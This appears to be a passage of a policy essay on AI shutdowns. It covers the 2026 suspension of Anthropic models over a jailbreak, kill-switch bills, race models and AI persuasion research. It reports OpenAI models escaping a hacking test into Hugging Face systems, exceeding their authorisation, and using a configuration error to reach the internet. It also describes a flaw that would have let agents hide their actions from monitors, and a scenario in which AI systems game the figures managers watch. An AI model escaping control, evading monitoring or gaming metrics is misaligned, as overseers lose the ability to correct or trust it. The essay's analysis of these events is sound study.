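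Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he didn't describe how. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it understood the real concern to be the jailbreak, for which officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same.

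Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including one of its small, cheap ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but two days after the order, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it.

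The government has never published its evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says the Center has tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. If so, it's hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide suspension.

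Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration was already fighting Anthropic, so the order is weaker evidence of how it would treat a company it liked.

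Even so, officials acted before anyone had shown that the jailbreak had led to harm. In that respect, the order resembles the 2001 grounding of aircraft, when managers acted on a suspicion they couldn't confirm.

### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security notes that the department had sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department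 had never used the 2018 power before.

Exported chips leave the country, but an AI model stays on the company's servers while customers send it questions over the internet and receive answers. Between 2009 and 2014 the Commerce Department had issued three opinions that using software remotely like this isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought the law didn't already cover it.

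Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the government might defend the order. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil counts as an export only if the technology or its source code is released. The government could argue that access amounts to release, because a user can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt the compiled form of a computer program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that doesn't count as a release, the possibility of copying a model probably doesn't either. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

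Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later testified that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

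Americans lost access to the models partly by accident. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users, so everyone lost access. A company with a reliable nationality check could obey the same order and keep serving Americans. An order restricting access by nationality would be useless for stopping a system that had escaped control, since such a system is equally dangerous whoever is using it.

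### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day. Mayer Brown's account indicates that the government had asked for the limited release. The order had therefore begun to affect how OpenAI launched its products, although OpenAI had not been ordered to do anything.

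Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. It says the new classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It acknowledges that probably no model can be made immune to every jailbreak. The models came back online while some of the danger remained, much as European flights resumed in 2010 while ash was still in the air.

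Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the letter ending the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right of appeal. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Kessler presented this uncertainty as an advantage. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew it had "tools" at its disposal to limit their models.

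### How much anyone depended on the models

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They had been able to use it for three days.

At least one customer said it couldn't do without the models. Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company can't regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Legion was trying to win a lawsuit and must have managed with older models until 9 June, but its claim still suggests how quickly a business can come to regard the newest model as essential.

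The order was meant to improve security, but it also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access to the models set back allied countries' cyber defences.

Most customers had a substitute, because Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, was still available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find all their programs that called the suspended models and consider rerouting them. Rerouting takes work and may require new legal checks, but it is much easier than rebuilding a department whose staff have forgotten how to do their jobs without AI.

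The June order is therefore good evidence that a government will act against a leading AI product, and that one company can switch such a product off worldwide within hours. It is very weak evidence about the deep dependence in Christiano's scenario. If anything, the speed of the protest is more worrying because so few people suffered. Eighty experts were asking for the models back within two days, although the product had been on sale for less than a week and the company's other models still worked.

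### The company pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. The models got out of the test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

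OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of all its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company barred the models from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

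ChatGPT and the other products people already used stayed online during the pauses, so customers lost nothing they already had. The companies lost time and some future revenue. We therefore can't infer from the pauses whether a company would withdraw a product its customers relied on, or whether those customers would tolerate it.

OpenAI slowed down twice without an order, which counts against a strong version of the free-rider argument. But each pause lasted weeks or less, and the company had selfish reasons for it. Its agents had attacked another business, and by October it had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position is protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators as well as protecting the public. Its incentives would be different if the danger fell on everyone equally and nobody could trace it to one developer.

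The pauses also depended on people noticing that something had gone wrong. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

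### Who could order a wider shutdown?

Oren Perez studied AI incidents and found that there was usually no usable way to stop the system, more often for legal than technical reasons. Somebody could often have turned the system off, but nobody clearly had the authority or duty to do so. Studies like this start from cases that went wrong, so they are likely to miss systems that someone stopped in time, which makes working shutdown mechanisms look rarer than they are. Many incidents also involve both legal and technical gaps, so their classification depends partly on the researcher's criteria.

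The June order fits his finding in one respect, since the technical part took an evening while lawyers were still arguing about the legal part weeks later. But a legal gap doesn't always prevent a shutdown. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and outside lawyers doubted it was valid, but the company obeyed at once because it faced criminal penalties if it didn't.

No federal statute was written for shutting down a dangerous AI system. Members of Congress have proposed several bills, but none had become law by the beginning of December 2026.

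| Proposal | What it would allow | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, limit or shut down a system | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Pending in the House, with changes under discussion |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies would have to build a kill switch and decide themselves when to use it | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
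| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled | In committee |

States may move faster than Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. California's recommendations of November 2026 include proposals on shutdowns, but companies don't have to follow them unless the state turns them into law.

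### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed plan was a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Lieu had been one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick's order in June, and his bill would supply much of what the order lacked, such as published triggers and a named official responsible for the decision. The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

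The bill would apply only to large developers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also run the system for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to remain able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable a single capability or shut everything down.

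The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of several kinds of incident. One is unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Others require no damage, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from its monitors, or gets unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. These triggers are relevant to Christiano's worry that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, because they would let an official act on a warning sign if somebody detected it. A gradual decline in the honesty of official statistics wouldn't obviously set off any of them.

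Orders would have to be proportionate, so an official might first tell a company to limit access or switch off one capability, and order a full shutdown only if the danger required it. The department would have no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself, and inspectors could check afterwards. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, which might not be enough to make a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue comply during a short dispute.

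The bill would also let the government require a developer to be ready to move services that rely on a suspended system to a backup or an earlier version. In June, Opus 4.8 happened to be available as a fallback. An earlier version wouldn't help if it had the same fault, which is quite possible when a company trains successive models in similar ways.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably wouldn't qualify either, because it involved a person misusing the model rather than a model acting against its developer's wishes. The bill also wouldn't easily reach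 a model whose weights anyone can download, because hundreds of small operators could be running copies, each earning far less than $500 million.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He argues that the OpenAI system did what its testers told it to do, and he doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His point about speed is fair for an attack that lasts minutes, but less persuasive for a danger that develops over days, since the Commerce Department got two models switched off within hours using a law poorly suited to the purpose.

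### Opposition and prospects

In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed a simpler rule requiring any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul said AI would soon be everywhere in the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He offered a committee to study the question, but Kennedy refused because he thought it would cause delay.

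Paul's example, which he used to oppose the bill, is about dependence on AI. If AI is checking prescriptions, an abrupt shutdown could itself hurt patients. That is a reason to arrange a backup before an emergency, and the reason grows stronger as more hospitals adopt the technology.

The other two bills go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and require government approval before companies release certain advanced models. Requiring approval in advance would put AI in a position similar to that of Japan's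 reactors after 2011. The other three bills would leave systems running unless someone decided to intervene.

President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down. Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

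The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and many voters told pollsters that AI and data centres had influenced their choice. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Several of the sponsors are Republicans, which makes an override more plausible than those numbers suggest. The law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain in its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January,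 after which he would have to introduce it again.

Trump's opposition to new laws is a poor guide to what his administration would do in an emergency. Three months before he called the danger a hoax, his commerce secretary got two of the world's most capable AI models taken offline by sending a letter. This fits Schubert's argument that governments look weaker than they are. The letter worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and was willing to obey. Without a statute, the next shutdown would again depend on an official finding an existing power that could be interpreted broadly enough to cover it, and on the company complying without waiting for a court ruling.

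## Would an AI threat produce the same willingness?

When the Commerce Department's letter took two AI models offline in June 2026, most users could go back to an older model and lost little. Switching off systems that people depend on would disrupt their lives much more, as the closures of 2001 and 2020 did. The earlier cases suggest eight conditions that make people willing to accept such disruption and governments able to impose it. An AI threat could meet most of these conditions or hardly any, depending on its form. Two invented scenarios show cases near each extreme.

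In the grid attack, AI agents break into a power grid's control systems one afternoon and cut power to several million people. Within hours, investigators identify the agents as copies of a commercial model that thousands of other businesses use.

In the slow decline, banks, tax offices and ministries let AI systems run more and more of their work. The systems improve the figures that managers watch, such as loan defaults and waiting times. Real conditions get worse over several years, but each harm has a plausible cause other than the AI systems. This is a version of Christiano's gradual loss of control.

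| Condition | Airspace, 2001 | Lockdowns, 2020 | Grid attack | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes: burning buildings on television | Yes: crowded hospitals | Yes: a blackout | No: reported figures improve |
| Agreed cause | Yes: hijackers | Mostly: a virus, though experts disputed how deadly it was | Partly: people know which agents did it, but not why | No: each harm has a rival explanation |
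| An action that plainly stops the harm | Yes: landing every aircraft | Partly: distancing slows the virus | Partly: cutting off the agents, if no copies remain elsewhere | No: no single system is at fault |
| Legal authority and a control point | Yes: one command centre | Partly: governments had legal powers, but millions of people had to comply | Partly: the developer's servers, under disputed legal powers | No: thousands of separate operators |
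| Self-interest in complying | Yes: any flight might be next | Mostly: weaker for the young | Partly: strong for the grid's operators, weak for the model's other users | No: whoever stops alone falls behind |
| Bearable cost | Yes: a few days without flights | Partly: relief payments and remote work helped | Partly: it depends on backups | No: too few people can still do the work |
| An end in sight | Partly: no date at first, but flights resumed within days | Partly: hope of falling infections and a vaccine | Partly: for one model, but not for AI in general | No: rebuilding human skills takes years |
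| Others doing the same | Hardly needed | Yes: neighbours locked down within days | Needed only for a wider halt | No: competitors report good results |

These scores are judgements and shouldn't be added up, because one missing condition can be enough to prevent a shutdown while another may hardly matter. For example, people in Britain accepted the March 2020 lockdown even though there was no plan for ending it. The conditions also come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so the table can show where an AI threat would resemble those cases, but not how likely a shutdown would be.

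### An attack on a power grid

The first decision after the grid attack would be easy. Engineers would cut the agents' connection to the grid, which they already ran, just as the air traffic managers of 2001 already ran the system they shut down. Nobody would have a reason to object, because nobody would lose anything.

The next decision would be whether to switch off the same model for its other users. The developer could probably do this within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But people would start to argue about the cause. A flaw in the model would make every other copy suspect, but the other copies might be safe if a criminal had instructed the agents or one customer had set them up carelessly.

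Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose that advocates use AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred reply in *Automation and Its Discontents* that an accident has to be alarming enough to make people act without doing irreparable damage, and that such an accident may never come. They also warn that when an AI system malfunctions and kills a small number of people, those who profit from AI may present it as a technical glitch they can fix. The grid attack is about the right size, but people could still dispute what it meant.

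The companies would sometimes be right, and a flaw that engineers can find and repair is a poor reason to switch off a useful system for long. Past shutdowns suggest that people will treat a whole class of things as dangerous when they can manage without it. Air traffic managers grounded every airliner because hijackers had seized a few, but Americans had to go without flights for only a few days. Japan left dozens of reactors idle that the tsunami had not damaged, but it could buy natural gas to replace their power.

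Switching off the model also might not end the danger. AI agents run on computers, whose owners can turn them off. If all the copies were on the developer's servers, the developer could probably stop them. But if the agents had copied themselves to rented or stolen machines, investigators would first have to find those machines. Even then, removing the agents wouldn't repair damaged equipment. If the power stayed off for another two days, some people would conclude that the shutdown had failed, and others that it hadn't gone far enough.

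The widest measure would be a general halt to advanced AI. A blackout is a vivid threat, so it would probably produce the MNM effect, the strong but short-lived reaction that Martin described. But the effect would add the most support for the narrowest measure. Once engineers had expelled the agents and restored power, the danger would no longer feel imminent, while all the drawbacks of a general halt would still lie ahead. Anyone who wanted a general halt would have to persuade people quickly, or have a law ready for officials to use before public attention moved on.

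### A decline that the figures hide

Suppose a bank's AI system lowers the bank's recorded defaults by lending struggling customers the money for their next payments, and a benefits office's system shortens the waiting list by rejecting any application with a small mistake. The managers of the bank and the benefits office both get bonuses in the second year.

By the fifth year more families are in debt and fewer get help. Higher interest rates, an older population and a new government's rule changes each explain part of this. In the eighth year a few researchers go door to door and find that households are much poorer than the official statistics suggest. Economists dispute the sample, and the ministries check the finding using the same kind of systems that produced the statistics.

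Nobody in this story faces the choice governments faced in March 2020, because there is no list of systems whose removal would end the harm. If one bank switched off its lending system, it would expose its own bad loans and perhaps fail, while competitors with the same problem still looked sound. Every year of delay makes a shutdown harder, because the people who used to judge loans and applications retire or find other work. By the time the researchers win their argument, people might be willing to shut the systems down but much less able to.

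In 2020, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to argue that people would handle an AI threat badly. A gradual rise of AI should have three advantages over a sudden one: institutions can learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. COVID-19 had offered all three, she argued, and most institutions had wasted them. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet few governments had stockpiled protective equipment, which is cheap. She reasoned that if governments won't take cheap precautions against a well-understood danger with tangible effects, they are even less likely to prepare for an intangible one. She also expected people who dismissed the risk to seem prudent and those who wanted early action to seem panicked.

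One reader replied that most institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for a danger that grew over years. He conceded that a slow danger might never create the sense of crisis that makes institutions hurry. A later comment noted that governments had generally reacted faster to the omicron variant than to the original virus, so they may get better at responding to warning signs similar to ones they have seen before. The slow decline would give them little practice, because officials would attribute each failure to some other cause.

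Barnett, who expects pressure for regulation to grow with AI's visible power, could reply that in the slow decline everyone would know AI was running the banks. Public unease could then lead to independent audits years before anyone had proved damage, and the audits might find it. This is the best hope for noticing the problem in time, but it depends on what people are uneasy about. A public worried about jobs or deepfakes could win strict rules on both without anyone checking whether the official statistics were still true.

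Sterri and Skjelbred think that job losses could build support for a ban on advanced AI research in a way that accidents can't. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it would give unions and small businesses in many countries a shared reason to demand a ban. But they think this depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If automation comes gradually, workers find jobs in other sectors, governments and employers placate opponents with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not having retrained. One objection is that AI may become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to start a revolt. They reply that investors will want profitable products at each stage, so automation should come first. That is plausible for products, but less reassuring about models that a company uses only internally.

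### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want AI to slow down. In a September 2026 poll, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In a March Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that development needs to slow down, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen.

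Very few people want AI development to stop, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, also from September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They preferred slowing AI development to stopping it, because most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and hoped it would bring medical and scientific breakthroughs.

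A slightly older survey, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), found higher support for a temporary pause, with 67% in favour and 16% against. The question described a proposal by "some experts" to pause until stronger regulations were in place, but mentioned no drawback, which probably encouraged people to agree. The pause would apply to the development of new systems and leave everyone with the AI they already had, so it resembles OpenAI's pauses of 2026 more than a shutdown.

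None of these figures comes from a question about what people would give up themselves. The downsides that pollsters did mention were for the country as a whole. In a December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. That suggests people can still support caution when reminded of the competition with China, though choosing it in a survey requires no sacrifice from them.

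An October 2026 poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos came closest to asking a personal question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% considered AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Many people would therefore expect to lose something if it went away. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make their own decisions without it. So the public already worries about dependence, even though the slow decline would be hard to see as it happened.

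The 2020 surveys by Alsan and colleagues suggest that naming a personal sacrifice would lower support, because people were warier of giving up a particular right than rights in general. A pollster could ask whether people would accept a month without AI at work, or slower medical appointments for a year, to remove a stated risk. The answers might not predict behaviour well, because people asked in calm times may underestimate what they would accept when frightened, as Britain's advisers underestimated the public's willingness in 2020.

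### What would still work during an AI shutdown?

Lockdowns stopped people from meeting but left the internet running. Office workers used video calls, shops took orders online, and governments paid relief into bank accounts. A broad AI shutdown might remove some of the services that made the lockdowns bearable. If AI systems approved payments, scheduled deliveries and answered calls for help, switching them off would cause damage and make that damage harder to cope with.

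How serious this is depends on what the order covers. Video calls and bank transfers worked before modern AI, and a government could switch off the most capable models while leaving ordinary software alone. In 2026 that would be disruptive but manageable in most offices. It will become harder if companies scrap their older software and let go of the staff who knew how to use it. Switching off advanced models would also harm computer security, because defenders now use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Networks would be more exposed to any attacker who kept using AI, including AI agents that had escaped the shutdown.

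Stopping an essential system can also kill people. Lockdown orders exempted hospitals, power stations and food shops, and an AI shutdown would need similar exemptions. But in the grid attack, the dangerous model might also be balancing supply on neighbouring grids. Leaving it on would risk a second attack, and turning it off without a backup could cause a second blackout. Even a successful shutdown could cause deaths that nobody counted at the time, as higher electricity prices probably did in Japan.

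Officials would find it hard to order a shutdown even if it were expected to save lives. Suppose that switching off an AI system would certainly kill 1,000 people, while leaving it on has a 1% chance of killing a million. The expected toll of leaving it on is 10,000, ten times higher. But if an official orders the shutdown, journalists can name many of the 1,000 victims, while nobody can identify the people it saved, and there is a 99% chance that the disaster would never have happened. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the public could at least see from rising hospital admissions what the measures were for.

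Unlike a virus, AI can also argue with the people trying to stop it, and it can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

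The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Letting debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 normally and 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

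In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers who were paid to talk with a stranger. The AI systems argued for positions the researchers had assigned, so the experiments don't show whether a system would argue against its own shutdown.

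These results do show that a company facing a shutdown order could use its AI as a powerful campaigning tool, even if the AI had no aims of its own. Supporters of the shutdown could also campaign with AI, unless the only persuasive models were the ones they wanted to switch off. Persuasion would matter little in the hours after a grid attack, when the power was out and the AI agents were disconnected. In the slow decline, people would consult AI systems every day for years, so even if the effect of persuasion fades within months, it could be renewed daily.

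### Would rivals stop too?

In 2020, one country's lockdown made it easier for its neighbours to order their own. With AI, a country that stops may give the lead to one that doesn't, so its decision could make rivals less willing to stop. This matters more for a long halt to advanced AI than for expelling AI agents from a power grid, which a country would do whatever its rivals did. Two recent papers disagree about whether a greater danger would persuade rivals to accept a long halt.

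Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model he first circulated in December 2025, argues that it wouldn't. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and in the simplest version the leader takes the whole prize. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* the probability that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, and *I* the leader's investment. Their expected payoffs are:

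- leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The leader's and follower's payoffs include the same term for the disaster. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves *pV* − *I*, so the disaster's cost doesn't affect the decision.

With a prize of 100, an investment of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 1,000 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each player prefers to lead. If the disaster is ten times worse, they expect to lose 1,930 and 2,000, so the advantage of leading is still 70. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but neither believes it can prevent deployment by waiting. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

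Tan concludes that a warning shot alone won't slow the race. It may convince both players that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect their choice. A warning shot could even speed up the race. Suppose each player believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then seems to lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the disaster would be. After a grid attack, each government might blame the other side's carelessness and decide that it had better win.

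In Tan's model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, or they could arrange for the winner to share the prize. If the two sides split it equally, neither gains by going first. Tan admits that the ideal deposit, twice each player's cost of a global disaster, would be more than anyone could pay.

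In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything of economic value. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which would be ruinous for both. A pausing state that wins faces no such risk, but pausing makes winning less likely. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control is worth −*C*. In the winner-takes-all case, the loser of a safe race gets nothing.

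Their formulas give two thresholds for *C* when the states are evenly matched and fairly confident that superintelligence is possible. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other does but will race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced. With more uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a middle case in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up.

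A government that took extinction seriously would surely consider it more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. On these assumptions, states keep racing because their leaders don't believe the danger is that great. Roussel and colleagues argue that this is changing, and cite opinion polls, the Biden executive order of 2023 and the safety institutes that followed it. This evidence is thin, since Trump revoked the order in 2025 and has called the danger a hoax. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its choice of assumptions therefore deserves a careful look, though none of this is a reason to reject the mathematics.

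| Question | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does a player expect if it holds back? | Its rival deploys anyway | Its rival may pause too |
| Does holding back reduce the danger? | No: the rival's AI is just as risky | Yes: a careful player may still win, with safe AI |
| When do the players choose? | At the end of a race already under way | Once, before anyone has won |
| What does second place bring? | Almost nothing, unless the winner shares | Anything from nothing to as much as first place |

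The most important disagreement is about whether holding back reduces the danger. Roussel and colleagues use "pausing" to mean developing AI more slowly and with perfect safety, so a state that pauses can still win. When the two states are evenly matched, one that pauses while its rival races has about an 18% chance of finishing first, and that chance makes pausing alone worthwhile.

If a pausing state could never beat a racing one, *C* would cancel out of a state's decision whether to pause or race, as *D* does in Tan's model. The risk of losing control would be 15% whichever state won, so racing would give the state a chance of victory without adding danger. A real shutdown is closer to this case, since a country that has switched off its AI isn't developing a safe version at the same time.

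A pause by both sides could survive even then. If each state were sure to win by breaking the agreement, it would still prefer to keep it if *C* were above about 2.3, because breaking it would replace a safe outcome with a 15% risk of disaster. Tan's model doesn't include this possibility because it begins when the rival is already committed. He acknowledges earlier work in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the players choose before the race begins and the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

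So the two papers are less opposed than their conclusions suggest. A greater danger gives states a reason to keep an agreement, but little reason to stop alone. Much depends on whether they can check each other's compliance. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both sides are far from winning, but to make one side speed up once it learns that the other is about to win.

In both models the winner takes everything, which probably overstates the value of winning. OpenAI shelved an AI model in autumn 2026 while its competitors carried on, which would make little sense if second place were worth nothing. If countries also decided they could tolerate finishing second, a grid attack might be enough to make them reach an agreement. The slow decline would have much less effect, because governments that can't see a danger have no reason to raise their estimate of *C*, and even in the more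 hopeful model such governments keep racing.
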